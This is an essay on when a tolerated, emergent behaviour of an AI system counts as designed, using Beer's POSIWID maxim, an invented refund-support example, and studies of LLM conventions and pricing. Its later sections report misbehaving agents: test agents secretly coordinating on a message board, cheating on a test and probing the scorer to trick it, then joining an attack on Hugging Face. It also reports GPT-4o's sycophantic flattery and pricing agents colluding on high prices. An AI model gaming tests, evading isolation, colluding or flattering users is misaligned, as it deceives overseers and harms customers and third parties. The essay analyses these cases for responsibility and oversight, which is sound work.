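# "The purpose of a system is what it does": when a tolerated AI behaviour counts as designed

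## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system that stays in use for months can settle into regular behaviour that nobody planned. For example, a customer-service chatbot might start asking people for the same document twice, or a recommendation feed might drift towards angrier posts. The people who run the system usually notice eventually and often correct the behaviour, but sometimes they leave it alone even though they could correct it. Is the behaviour then part of the system's design, or is it still an accident? The answer affects who is responsible for the results, whether anyone has to report them, and when the people in charge must step in.

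The debate predates today's AI and goes back to Beer's rule, the British management consultant Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does (POSIWID). Applying the rule to AI requires a few defined terms. The *developer* is the organisation that trains a model. The *operator* is whoever runs an AI system in use and can change, limit or stop it. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. A *pattern* is a behaviour that recurs often enough for someone to predict it, so a single bad answer does not count. An *emergent pattern* is one that nobody specified and that arises from the interaction of parts, users and feedback. Such patterns are a known hazard of current models. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, notes that models can behave in ways their creators did not expect, and that contact with other changing systems, including other models, can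 make this worse.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, an online shop answers complaints through an AI support agent built on a model the shop rents from a developer. The shop has tuned the agent on the number of customer requests, or tickets, it closes. Every month, 10,000 customers are entitled to a $40 refund. In month 1, 300 of them give up before they get it, and in month 4, 900 do.

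The operator's dashboard shows the rise in month 4, but the operator changes nothing until month 9. A fix would cost 20,000 dollars, less than the 24,000 dollars the operator saves each month from the 600 additional lost refunds compared with month 1. If the count stays at 900 from month 4 through month 8, 3,000 more customers go without their money than at the old rate, and the operator keeps an extra 120,000 dollars. We can't tell from these figures why the operator waited. The engineers may have had a long queue of other work, or a manager may have seen the savings and liked them.

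The weak point in this shop is the measure, because a ticket closes both when the customer has the refund and when the customer stops replying. Real products count in a similar way. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness*, a page of instructions for companies that build agents with its software, lists an outcome called "Resolved implied". Depending on the set-up, this can include sessions that time out without the customer confirming that anything worked. Counting this way is partly reasonable, since plenty of satisfied people leave without saying so, but the log doesn't distinguish them from people who gave up. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on the forum of the software company Intercom, a customer raises a related complaint that the system credits Fin, Intercom's support agent, with resolving conversations in which a human colleague had to reply after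 it.

### Where an AI system's behaviour comes from

Developers shape a chatbot's answers through training rather than writing them line by line. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this. The company starts with a base model that has already learned from a large body of data. It then trains the model on sample responses, written by people or existing models, that show what a good answer looks like. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model produces several responses to a prompt. OpenAI rates them and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

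The ratings come from several *reward signals*. Some measure whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it, and the developer decides how much weight each gets. The resulting behaviour depends on the balance between them, so it is hard to predict from any one signal. In April 2025, an update to the model GPT-4o made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been holding the sycophancy in check.

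A system's behaviour depends on more than its training. An operator also places a *system prompt*, a standing set of written instructions, at the start of every conversation. Behaviour also depends on who the users are, what information about them the system has stored, and what tools it can use. The system also keeps changing after launch. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

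These parts lie in different hands. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, divides the life of a machine-learning system into five layers, from the choice of objective to care after launch, and assigns each to identifiable people. Applied to the shop, a division along his lines comes out roughly like this:

| What shapes the behaviour | Who controls it | In the refund example |
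|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer | The text and sample answers behind the rented model |
| Reward signals | The developer, or an operator that tunes the model further | The shop's score for tickets closed |
| System prompt | The operator | The rules on who gets a refund and what proof the agent requests |
| Setting of use | The operator, and users through what they type | The agent as first point of contact; the closing of silent tickets |
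| Later updates | The developer for the model, the operator for what surrounds it | The 20,000-dollar fix |

Control and knowledge may belong to different parties. The developer of the rented model may never see the shop's dashboard, and the shop probably cannot inspect the data behind the model. In the refund example, the operator has both the number and the means to change it, which makes its inaction interesting.

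### Four meanings of "designed"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word itself, which can mean at least four things.

A behaviour is *specified in advance* if someone wrote it down as what the system should do. The shop specified that the system should close tickets, but nobody specified that customers should give up on refunds.

It can be *aimed at*, either as a goal or as a means to one. This differs from being specified, because people often write down something other than what they want. The shop presumably wanted customers' complaints settled, and wrote down closed tickets as the nearest thing it could count. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that it is practically impossible to put a developer's intent into a formal objective without loss. They add that even a perfect objective would not be enough, because errors in the learning process guarantee that the trained model departs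 from it systematically.

A behaviour can be *produced by design choices*, whether or not anyone had it in mind. In Hilbert's example, someone who makes a die with only one possible result knows how it will land, while the maker of an ordinary six-sided die chooses the distribution of results but not the result of each roll. Hilbert treats a large language model as a die with astronomically many sides, whose odds the developer shaped. In this sense, the customers' giving up is designed if it follows from the shop's decision to reward closed tickets and to count silence as closure.

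Last, a behaviour can be *knowingly kept*, meaning that someone saw it, could have removed it, and let it run. A reader named Rob argues for taking this seriously in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, a 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Rob's view is that people who continue a system while knowing its outcomes tacitly accept those outcomes as its real purpose.

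So "was the refund pattern designed?" has no single answer. Nobody specified the pattern, but the shop's choices produced it, and from month 4 the shop knowingly kept it. The figures cannot show whether anyone aimed at it. Confusion arises when a speaker establishes one of these meanings and the listener hears another. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, a popular essay on Beer's maxim, recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are "precisely what it was designed to do". This wording adds a designer with a plan to Beer's maxim, which concerns what a system does. A reader could accept that description of the shop because its choices did produce the lost refunds, and come away believing that somebody had wanted them.

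Official documents have not settled on a wording either. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the definition of an AI system through several of them. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wrote of "human-defined objectives" and of systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restored "designed to operate" but not "human-defined objectives", and in July 2026 a United Nations panel left out both. Salvaggio reads this as a drift that obscures the role of developers, and the changes in wording support him. But restoring "designed to operate" would not answer the question about the shop. The European text describes the system's autonomy as designed, but leaves open whether a pattern that later arises under that autonomy counts as designed too.

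### Intended, foreseen, foreseeable, tolerated

Four further words describe the people rather than the system.

A result is *intended* when someone aims at it, as a goal or as a means to one. A baker who gets up at four so that the bread is ready by six intends to get up at four, even if he hates it. Hilbert cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe for the point that someone who chooses a means to an end cannot deny intending the means. If a manager at the shop used the lost refunds to reach a savings target, she intended them, even if she felt sorry for the customers.

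A result is *foreseen* when the person acting actually expects it, whether or not she wants it. Someone who mows the lawn early on a Sunday may know that the noise will wake the neighbours. She wants short grass and would be just as happy if they slept through it.

A result is *foreseeable* when a reasonable person in the same position would have expected it, even if this person did not. Suppose a father puts a full cup of coffee on the edge of a low table beside a toddler. He is thinking about something else, so the spill surprises him, but most people would have expected it. Lawyers cover both foreseen and foreseeable results with the phrase "knew or should have known", which Hilbert uses to grade blame.

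*Toleration* means knowing of a pattern, being able to change it, and leaving it in place. A homeowner tolerates a banging garden gate if she hears it every night, has a new latch in the drawer, and does not fit it. All three conditions are required, so a tenant who hears the gate but has no right to alter it does not tolerate the banging in this sense, and neither does an owner who sleeps through it and does not know about it.

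Toleration involves foresight, because once the shop has seen the figure for month 4, it has every reason to expect a similar one in month 5. Whether toleration also involves intention is disputed. It does not obviously do so, since the homeowner tolerates a banging gate but gains nothing from it. The shop, however, gains 24,000 dollars a month. Courts care about the difference between foresight and intention because, as *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) explains, intent bears on whether someone has assented to something, how much blame a person deserves, and who has a duty to guard against a foreseeable risk.

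### Four moments

What an operator knows changes over time, so a verdict that is right for one month can be wrong for another. Four moments matter. *Launch* is when the system goes into use. *First sight* is when the operator learns of the pattern. The *first chance to act* is when the operator first has a workable way to change it. The *decision* is when someone with authority chooses to change the pattern or leave it.

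The shop's launch was in month 1. The lost refunds were at most foreseeable then, because a careful person might have asked what happens to a ticket when the customer goes quiet. First sight came in month 4, and from then on the pattern was a *known behaviour*, meaning one that the operator has already recorded. The first chance to act came in the same month, because the fix was available at a known price. It might have come later under a different contract, for instance if only the developer could alter the agent and took two months to do so. It would be hard to say that the shop tolerated the pattern during those two months, although it could still have warned customers or switched the agent off.

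The decision is the difficult one, because there is no record of anyone choosing anything before the shop changes the agent in month 9. One can read the five months as an unrecorded decision or as a failure to decide, which is a different kind of fault.

In ChatGPT's sycophantic update of 2025, the same four moments fell within days of each other. OpenAI began the launch on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as it wanted. Late that night it changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began a *rollback*, a return to an earlier version or setting to remove a behaviour, which took about 24 hours. The date of first sight can still be disputed, because some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported before launch that the model "felt" slightly off. They had not explicitly named sycophancy, and the company went ahead because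 the users in a small trial seemed to like the update. If vague unease counts as seeing a pattern, first sight came before launch; otherwise, the testers' remarks bear only on what OpenAI could have foreseen.

### Four answers

Under Beer's rule, what a system regularly does is its purpose, so the lost refunds are part of the purpose of the shop's agent, whatever anyone there intended. Alexander, in the Astral Codex Ten post that started the discussion among his readers, argues that a known effect need not be part of the purpose. For example, the carbon dioxide from New York's buses is a side effect of transporting New Yorkers. Others consider why the operator kept the pattern, using a *retention test* of whether the operator would have removed it if it had not brought its benefit. Hilbert traces every behaviour of an AI system to human design choices, and grades each party's responsibility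 by how specific its intent was and by what it knew or should have known.

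## How a running AI system settles into patterns nobody planned

All four answers assume that an AI system can acquire a regular behaviour without anyone planning it. A language model picks each word partly at random, so it handles the same request in slightly different ways. Feedback, such as a thumbs-up, a closed ticket or a sale, then favours some of these variants. The favoured variants become more common when the developer or operator trains the model on the results, or when the system includes a record of past results in the model's next prompt. Users and other systems then adapt to the new behaviour, which changes the feedback. For example, if a new habit annoys some customers so much that they stop rating the system, the remaining ratings come from people who like the habit.

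### A small advantage, compounded

Suppose the online shop's support agent opens 2 percent of its replies by praising the customer's patience, though nobody asked it to. Customers approve of 55 percent of the replies with praise and 50 percent of those without. The shop tunes the agent to imitate approved replies.

Of 10,000 replies, 200 contain praise. Customers approve of 110 of those and 4,900 of the other 9,800, so praise appears in 110 of the 5,010 approved replies, or about 2.2 percent. After one round of imitating the approved replies, the agent uses praise at that rate. If *x* is the share of replies with praise, the share after one round is 55*x* / (55*x* + 50(1 − *x*)). Each round multiplies the odds of praise by 1.1, so an update of ten such rounds multiplies them by about 2.6.

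| Update | Replies with praise | Approval across all replies |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 5% | 50.3% |
| 2 | 12% | 50.6% |
| 3 | 26% | 51.3% |
| 4 | 48% | 52.4% |
| 5 | 71% | 53.5% |
| 6 | 86% | 54.3% |
| 7 | 94% | 54.7% |

A manager who watches only the approval rate sees a modest improvement. Someone who reads a sample of replies would probably notice the praise by the third update, when about one reply in four opens with it, and could remove those replies from the tuning data. Real training is more complicated because developers balance several reward signals, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

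*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce by examining its components separately. The rise in praise would not qualify, even though nobody specified it, because anyone with the two approval rates could have calculated it. This stricter definition would leave out many of the patterns for which an operator could most fairly be blamed, because they were predictable.

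### Reward and inertia

Now suppose that after the seventh update customers tire of the praise and approve of both kinds of reply equally often. The odds stop changing, so the praise stays at 94 percent. Feedback rewarded the pattern during the seven updates, but now it neither rewards nor discourages it, so the pattern persists by *inertia*.

An operator cannot tell which of these is happening from a log that shows a steady 94 percent, but could find out by cutting the praise back to 2 percent. If customers still prefer praise, it will return to 94 percent in seven updates, and if they are indifferent, it will stay at 2 percent. The difference matters for the retention test and for theories that explain a thing's function by why it persists, because a pattern that persists through inertia may bring its operator no benefit.

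### Conventions among language-model agents

Feedback can produce a pattern even when nobody retrains the model. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) showed this with groups of 24 agents, all copies of the same language model. In each round, two agents drawn at random each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. Each agent's prompt included its last five interactions but not the fact that it belonged to a group.

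With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by round 15. The least advanced model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

The agents settle on a shared choice because of how they react to success and failure. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents built on Llama 3.1 kept their letter after a match 99.4 percent of the time and switched after a mismatch 97.3 percent of the time. Once one letter is slightly more common, agents using it match more often and keep it, while agents using the other letter fail more often and switch.

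The groups also developed preferences that the individual agents lacked. With no memory of earlier rounds, an agent built on Llama 3.1 chose the letter M 50.8 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By its third interaction the figure was 56.3 percent, and the groups went on to favour M. Testing a single agent before launch would not have revealed this preference, but someone logging the group's choices round by round could have seen it emerge and stepped in.

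Agents earn points for matching, so an agent that switches letters alone does worse. This helps keep a convention in place even though the group would score just as well with another letter. Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the rival letter, to test how hard a convention is to overturn. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 percent of the group, depending on the model and the letter. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents.

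Two critics, Barrie and Törnberg, object that the models may recognise this kind of game from their training text and reproduce the expected result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that every model they asked took the game to involve a single opponent. If pairs had rigidly kept their first shared letter, which the models described as the best strategy, different pairs would have stuck to different letters and the group would never have agreed. This is a good answer about the group's behaviour, but the models may still have learned from text that repeating a success is sensible, and the researchers accept that this is possible. An operator could have foreseen from existing theory that the group would agree on some convention, but often not which letter it would choose.

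### Pricing agents that settle on high prices

Agents can settle on a letter without harming anyone, but if they settle on a high price, customers pay more. Economists compare such prices with two benchmarks. At the *competitive price*, no seller can earn more by changing its own price alone. The *monopoly price* is what a single owner of all the sellers would charge.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) built on a simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used in 2020. The 2020 study tested Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error what each choice earns in the long run. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. They responded to a price cut with cuts of their own, which they gradually reversed over several periods. Learning this took long training, so some economists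 doubted that anything similar would happen in practice.

Fish and her co-authors replaced these programs with two agents built on GPT-4, each setting the price for one firm over 300 periods. Each agent saw the prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written for itself. The researchers instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating with the rival. They ran 21 markets with each of two wordings of the instructions. In the "profit" wording, they told the agent to avoid actions that undermine profitability. In the "undercutting" wording, they pointed out that a firm usually sells more when it prices below its competitor.

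Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit wording led to substantially higher prices and to total profits close to those of a monopoly. The researchers then reset the runs to early periods and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose substantially, so concern about price wars was one cause of the high prices. The main results held in a later test with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

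The operator could have changed the instructions, but a reviewer would be unlikely to object to a sentence asking an agent to protect profits. The problem shows up in the prices, but only someone who knows the competitive price level would notice it. The researchers could calculate that level because they had chosen the formula for customer demand. A shopkeeper usually can't, and may credit the high margin to good management.

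Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and reproduced only part of the result. The wording again affected prices, with 76 percent of runs with the profit wording ending above the competitive price, against 29 percent with the undercutting wording. But Garra did not reproduce the finding that both wordings lead to high prices. Only about 5 percent of the profit-wording runs exceeded the monopoly price, and the average price under the undercutting wording was below the competitive one.

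Garra also tried three remedies. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level when the instructions used the profit wording. Adding another seller that set its prices at random had the strongest effect. An operator can add the warning on its own, but the other two remedies require a regulator or a change in the market.

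*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) enlarged the market to four sellers and used the cheapest models from four companies, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each combination. Lee measured the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers captured. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79 percent on average, compared with 72 percent in all-Gemini markets and 24 percent in all-DeepSeek markets. All-GPT markets captured none of it, but they were not competitive either. Their average price was 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, and it never settled.

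Lee's all-Gemini markets also contain a clear case of inertia. Every Gemini agent opened at a price of 3.00. In 16 of the 20 runs, the agents then settled at prices that earned near-monopoly profits. In the other four they stayed at 3.00, where each earned less than half of its competitive profit. The agents described this in their written notes as a stable, cooperative arrangement that no firm had reason to leave, but a lower price would have earned more.

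Inertia may support profitable patterns as well. Across all of Lee's markets, Gemini agents changed their price in half of the periods from 2 to 30, but in only 8 percent of the periods after that. A high profit therefore does not prove that profit keeps the price in place. An operator is more likely to investigate a frozen price that loses money than one that makes money. Both appear as identical prices that barely move, and the operator could test either by making the agent try a different price for a few periods.

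The way an operator connects a model to the market also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared set-ups in a market for identical goods. Agents that saw the full record of past prices, including the rival's, and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Agents that received a summary and revised a range of possible prices every 25 periods moved towards the competitive level when they faced each other. Most conventional learning programs also ended up there, though one, UCB, kept prices near the ceiling when it played against itself. Operators choose the record and the timetable before launch, so testing more than one set-up gives them an early chance to prevent high prices.

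### A message board among agents meant to work alone

In the experiments on letters and prices, researchers brought the agents together on purpose, but in July 2026 a group pattern formed among agents that were supposed to have no contact. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that on 8 July OpenAI started testing hacking skills in runs that launched tens of thousands of agents. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and investigated the events with Redwood, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had begun communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

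In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt describes how the board grew. It began with one agent that had concluded it could not solve its task legitimately. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted, and they used the board to help each other cheat on the test. The steps resemble those in the worked example. One agent out of very many did something unusual, others found the result useful, and their contributions gave later agents more reason to join.

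The pattern also outlasted the agent that started it. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), that agent was running out of its allotted compute and handed its work to another agent with more available. Without any plan from OpenAI, the successor assigned jobs to other agents and the group developed its own management rules.

OpenAI first had a chance to see the pattern well before July. Greenblatt, citing a presentation by OpenAI, notes that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. OpenAI's own account traces the board to training runs it began in May and June. Monitoring for messages between supposedly isolated agents could have exposed the board then, and the company could have closed the channel or stopped the runs. It could have done the same in the first hours of the July test. But Greenblatt doesn't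 say when anyone at OpenAI noticed the boards. Without that date, the episode is not evidence of toleration, although the use of boards in training does make their return in July look foreseeable.

It is hard to say how far reward sustained the board. Agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. This suggests that the prospect of a better score kept the activity going during the test. Training in May and June may also have rewarded agents for using the boards, if using them raised the agents' scores. The investigators could not settle this because they looked almost entirely at data from 7 to 13 July.

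### How far the results carry over

The convention experiments were deliberately simple. The agents met at random, shared the same model and chose between meaningless letters. Deployed agents often deal with the same partners repeatedly, and some of their options are better than others. Flint Ashery and colleagues list social networks, mixtures of models and more realistic conventions as future work. Their results are good evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss a group pattern, but they don't show how often such patterns arise in commercial systems.

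In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested pricing agents under several differences that real sellers would have. Two similar, patient agents reached prices 22 percent above the competitive level. This figure fell to 10 percent when one agent cared only about immediate profit, to 7 percent when one had less market data, and to 3 percent when there were five sellers. However, three sellers reached 36 percent, and pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference.

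Lee's results fit this picture only in part. Four Claude agents charged on average over 40 percent more than the competitive price, compared with 11 percent for the four agents in the study by Keppo and colleagues. Mixing models from different companies made no significant difference on average, but in markets with one agent from each company, the agents captured just 2 percent of the additional profit. The results depend so much on the model and the number of sellers that nobody can infer the price level in a real market from a laboratory average.

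Most evidence from real markets concerns pricing software in general. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose after both rivals in a local market adopted such software, but not when only one did. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites further field evidence, including work on rental housing in the United States. Keppo and colleagues consider the use of language models in pricing too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

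The July incident is closer to real-world use because the agents attacked a real company. But it happened during a test, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes it mainly to an internal prototype not intended for release. The investigators estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity.

The pricing experiments also had no manager who reviewed the prices or changed the instructions during a run. A business usually has someone who can do both while the system is running, and that person's conduct is at issue here.

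## Stafford Beer's view that behaviour shows purpose

An outsider can seldom find out why a manager leaves a pattern in place, but Beer's rule lets the outsider start from what the system does. Beer (1926–2002) worked in cybernetics, which he described as the science of regulating large, probabilistic systems, and had earlier been production controller of a steelworks. He set out the rule in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) and repeated it in *Diagnosing the System for Organizations* (1985). He still held to it in October 2001, in an address at the University of Valladolid that the journal *Kybernetes* published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002).

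Beer argued in 1979 that a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions", a line quoted in *A System Is Designed to Do Exactly What It Does, Or...* (Jose, 2022). He added that there is no point in claiming a purpose that the system constantly fails to fulfil. At Valladolid he said that the maxim stands for a bald fact. Squishy Computer's newsletter essay *POSIWID* quotes him calling this fact "a better starting point in seeking understanding" than good intentions, expectations, moral judgement or ignorance of circumstances.

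Beer has a good point about evidence. A company can keep stating an aim whatever happens, so the statement doesn't help anyone predict what the company will do next. Past behaviour does help, since someone who knew only that 900 of the online shop's customers lost their refunds in month 4 could have made a fair guess about month 5. Besides, the people who run a company want different things, so there may be no single intention to discover, even by questioning them all.

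### The system as a black box

Beer's method treats the system as a *black box*, one whose inner rules the observer cannot inspect. In *The Viable System Model* (1989) he says he learned this in military operational research, the use of scientific analysis to plan operations. An analyst cannot see the rules that determine how an enemy responds to a situation, but can record the situations and responses and look for regularities.

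He applied the approach to companies. The appendix to *Diagnosing the System* tells the analyst to first choose a "system-in-focus" and hang a chart of it on the wall, because people lose sight of their choice more easily than they expect. If a corporation with six divisions is in focus, each division is a black box. The analyst notes how the corporation manages the divisions and ignores how they manage themselves. To study the inside of a division, the analyst must draw a new chart with that division in focus.

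The rented model behind the shop's support agent is a black box too. An analyst following Beer would record how many customers are entitled to a refund, how many get it, how many stop replying, and what the managers do when they see the numbers. If the shop's website promised that customers come first, the analyst would ignore the promise while compiling the record and compare the two afterwards.

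Beer also distrusted stated aims because managers often believe them. In *The Culpabliss Error* (1996), a talk marking his seventieth birthday, he argues that people manage "surrogate worlds", simplified and usually outdated pictures that they mistake for reality. He retells the story of a London department store that divided each department's profit by its floor area to find the best use of the space. The rest rooms, which had coin-operated cubicles, came out highest. Managers reading the shop's dashboard could make the same mistake if they counted every closed ticket as a satisfied customer.

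Good intentions don't fix this, and Beer drew on the British psychiatrist and cyberneticist Ross Ashby to explain why. Ashby called the number of distinguishable states of a system its *variety*, and showed that a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes only if it has enough variety of its own. As Beer put it, simple controls, "so far from not going wrong", cannot go right. The shop's score has too little variety because it counts a customer who has the money the same as one who has given up. An agent tuned on that score therefore gets no signal that steers it away from wearing customers down, even if its managers want it to avoid doing so.

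### The spare parts and the train

In *The Heart of Enterprise*, Beer applies the rule to his own troubles as a customer. His car manufacturer supplied spare parts by moving them between repair shops. This took so long that his car would break down again and need a different part before the local garage had finished the earlier repair. Beer guessed that the company saw this as a way to minimise the capital tied up in spare parts, but to him it was a system for not supplying them.

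Both descriptions fit the same facts. The company saves money on its stock, and Beer has a car that does not run. Somebody at the company may well have intended the saving, and probably nobody intended to leave Beer without a working car, but the system produced both results equally regularly.

His other example is more of a joke. Beer lived in west Wales, forty miles from a mainline station, which he had to reach on a small diesel train that was noisy with tourists and had no smoking carriage. He concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by rail, and that of the diesel train was to stop him working or smoking on the way. A tourist on the same train could have concluded, on equally good evidence, that its purpose was to give families a day out.

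Beer admitted that these examples might be absurd, but he concluded from them that observers impute purpose to a system. One system can therefore have as many purposes as it has observers with different interests, and nobody needs to have intended any of them. The examples also show that an observer may have little evidence, since Beer's experience of the train is good evidence of how the railway affected him but poor evidence of what it did for everybody else.

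The American systems scientist Donella Meadows gives a more careful account of the inference in *Thinking in Systems* (2008). She advises watching the system for a while. If a frog turns right and catches a fly, then turns left and catches a fly, then turns round and catches another, its purpose has to do with catching flies, not with turning. The observer identifies the purpose from the result that stays the same while the movements vary. Meadows applies the idea to a government that proclaims its concern for the environment but spends little money or effort on it, and concludes that protecting the environment is not that government's purpose.

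Meadows agrees with Beer that a system can have a purpose that no person has. Her example is drug addiction and the crime that goes with it. Nobody wants the problem, but several groups keep it going between them: users want relief from pain, dealers want money, governments ban the drugs, and other citizens want to protect themselves more than they want to help addicts recover.

### Three ways to read the rule

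People who quote the rule may be making any of three claims. The *descriptive* reading is that anyone who wants to understand a system should start from its behaviour. The *diagnostic* reading adds that a system that persistently fails at its stated aim is probably serving some other aim, which an observer can look for. The *accusatory* reading is that somebody wanted every outcome the system produces.

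If the rule is read as a description, the shop has to accept very little. The agent closes tickets, and in month 4 some of those tickets belong to 900 customers who never received their $40. Nobody at the shop could reasonably dispute this, and they have not yet been accused of anything. The Valladolid address supports this reading most directly, since Beer offers behaviour there as a starting point for understanding.

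The engineer Bill Livingston claims credit for the acronym POSIWID. According to the POSIWID blog, he heard Beer use the phrase in a 1986 speech in Orlando, found it ungainly and shortened it. In 1993 he gave Beer a pen engraved with the acronym, and Beer chuckled. Livingston treats the descriptive reading as an absolute rule, in which what a system does is by definition its purpose. He reports that he has never met a counterexample, but a definition cannot have one. If "purpose" only means what the shop's agent regularly does, then calling the lost refunds its purpose adds no information beyond the figure of 900.

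The diagnostic reading is more informative, and it can turn out to be wrong. In the shop's case, it suggests that something other than settling complaints governs the agent's behaviour, and the score for closed tickets is an obvious candidate. An investigator could test this by changing the score so that silence no longer counts as success. If fewer refunds are then lost, the score was responsible.

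Beer reasoned this way about bureaucracies. In a talk printed in *The Falcondale Collection*, he describes support departments, such as computing or maintenance, that begin to work for their own survival instead of for the operations they should serve. He called this "pathological autopoiesis", after the biological term for the way living things continually produce themselves. He liked the idea because it explained the behaviour, whereas people usually just complained about "damn bureaucrats". He did not always keep explanation separate from blame, since he then complained about civil servants who award themselves huge pensions.

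On the accusatory reading, someone at the shop wanted 900 people to go without their money. The figures are not enough to establish that, and Beer's main texts give the reading little support. It would imply that someone planned the Welsh train to interfere with his smoking, and at Valladolid he set aside moral judgement along with good intentions. *The Culpabliss Error* gives an even clearer case. Experts in hygiene sealed each of Beer's diabetes pills in a blister pack, although diabetes often makes the fingers clumsy, so he frequently took his pill "straight from the floor". This result was regular and predictable, but Beer never suggests that the experts wanted it.

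Dash's essay shows how popular use has turned the rule into a stronger claim. At first he treats design as only a useful assumption. He later states it as fact when he describes innocent people held in dangerous conditions in American jails because they cannot afford bail, calling this "the system working correctly". On his account, anyone who protests is not reporting a bug. Yet he also writes that intent matters far less than impact, so he isn't quite claiming that officials want prisoners to suffer.

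Dash chose the strong wording for a practical reason. He argues that people who think an institution is merely broken keep supporting it in the hope that it will recover, when they should be pressing those in charge to change it. That may be sound advice about bail, but as a general rule, his principle that "the machine is never broken" erases the difference between a fault that is quickly corrected and one that is tolerated, which matters for AI systems. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to ChatGPT within days. On Dash's principle, the model was working correctly until the rollback, just as it would have been if OpenAI had kept the update for years. Squishy Computer raises a related concern about people who lob the maxim "like a grenade" at a system from a safe distance, since a verdict of good or bad conveys very little about how the system works.

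### Why repetition counts

One lost refund is weak evidence of a system's purpose. A system that handles 10,000 refunds a month will sometimes fail, and Beer's remark concerns constant failure. A failure that recurs after the operator knows about it is stronger evidence, because the operator has had chances to correct it and has not done so.

For a rough calculation, suppose that a shop trying to correct the agent has a 50 percent chance of succeeding in any month, while a shop that puts something else first has a 10 percent chance. An outsider initially thinks it 20 percent likely that this shop puts something else first. A month without a fix is 1.8 times as likely if it does (0.9 against 0.5), so after one such month the outsider's estimate rises to 31 percent. After five, from month 4 through month 8, it is about 83 percent.

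These probabilities are invented, but the calculation shows why it matters whether the shop knew about the lost refunds. If nobody there had noticed them, a fix would have been unlikely whatever the shop's priorities were, and the outsider would have learned almost nothing about those priorities from five months without one. The calculation also treats each month as independent evidence. If the only engineer who could alter the agent was ill from month 4 to month 8, the five months amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

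As Meadows' frog illustrates, a result that returns after different corrections is better evidence than one that has only lasted a long time. Suppose the shop rewrites the agent's messages in month 5 and shortens its forms in month 6, and each time the number of lost refunds dips and then climbs back to 900. That pattern would suggest that something in the set-up, such as the ticket score, keeps causing the lost refunds. The managers' attempts to fix the problem would also count in their favour.

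Even a high estimate supports only the conclusion that something else took priority. The retention test is meant to determine whether that was the money saved.

### What the rule leaves open

Beer's rule does not settle who is to blame, and his method was not designed to. In the appendix to *Diagnosing the System*, he warns that the boxes in his charts do not stand for individuals or departments. He adds that causality is "a concept of little use" in cybernetics because the feedback loops in an organisation affect one another. An engineer can perhaps repair the shop's agent without knowing who caused what, but a customer who wants compensation needs to know.

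When Beer wrote about blame, he used a different idea, "culpabliss", his word for culpable ignorance of consequences. It applies to people who take or neglect a decision without acknowledging its predictable results. He proposed a newspaper column on the worst cases, headed "They should have known". Beer is blaming people for foreseeable results, whatever purpose an observer might impute to the system. Culpabliss could fit the shop at launch, but it fits less well from month 4 onwards, because a manager who has read the dashboard is no longer ignorant.

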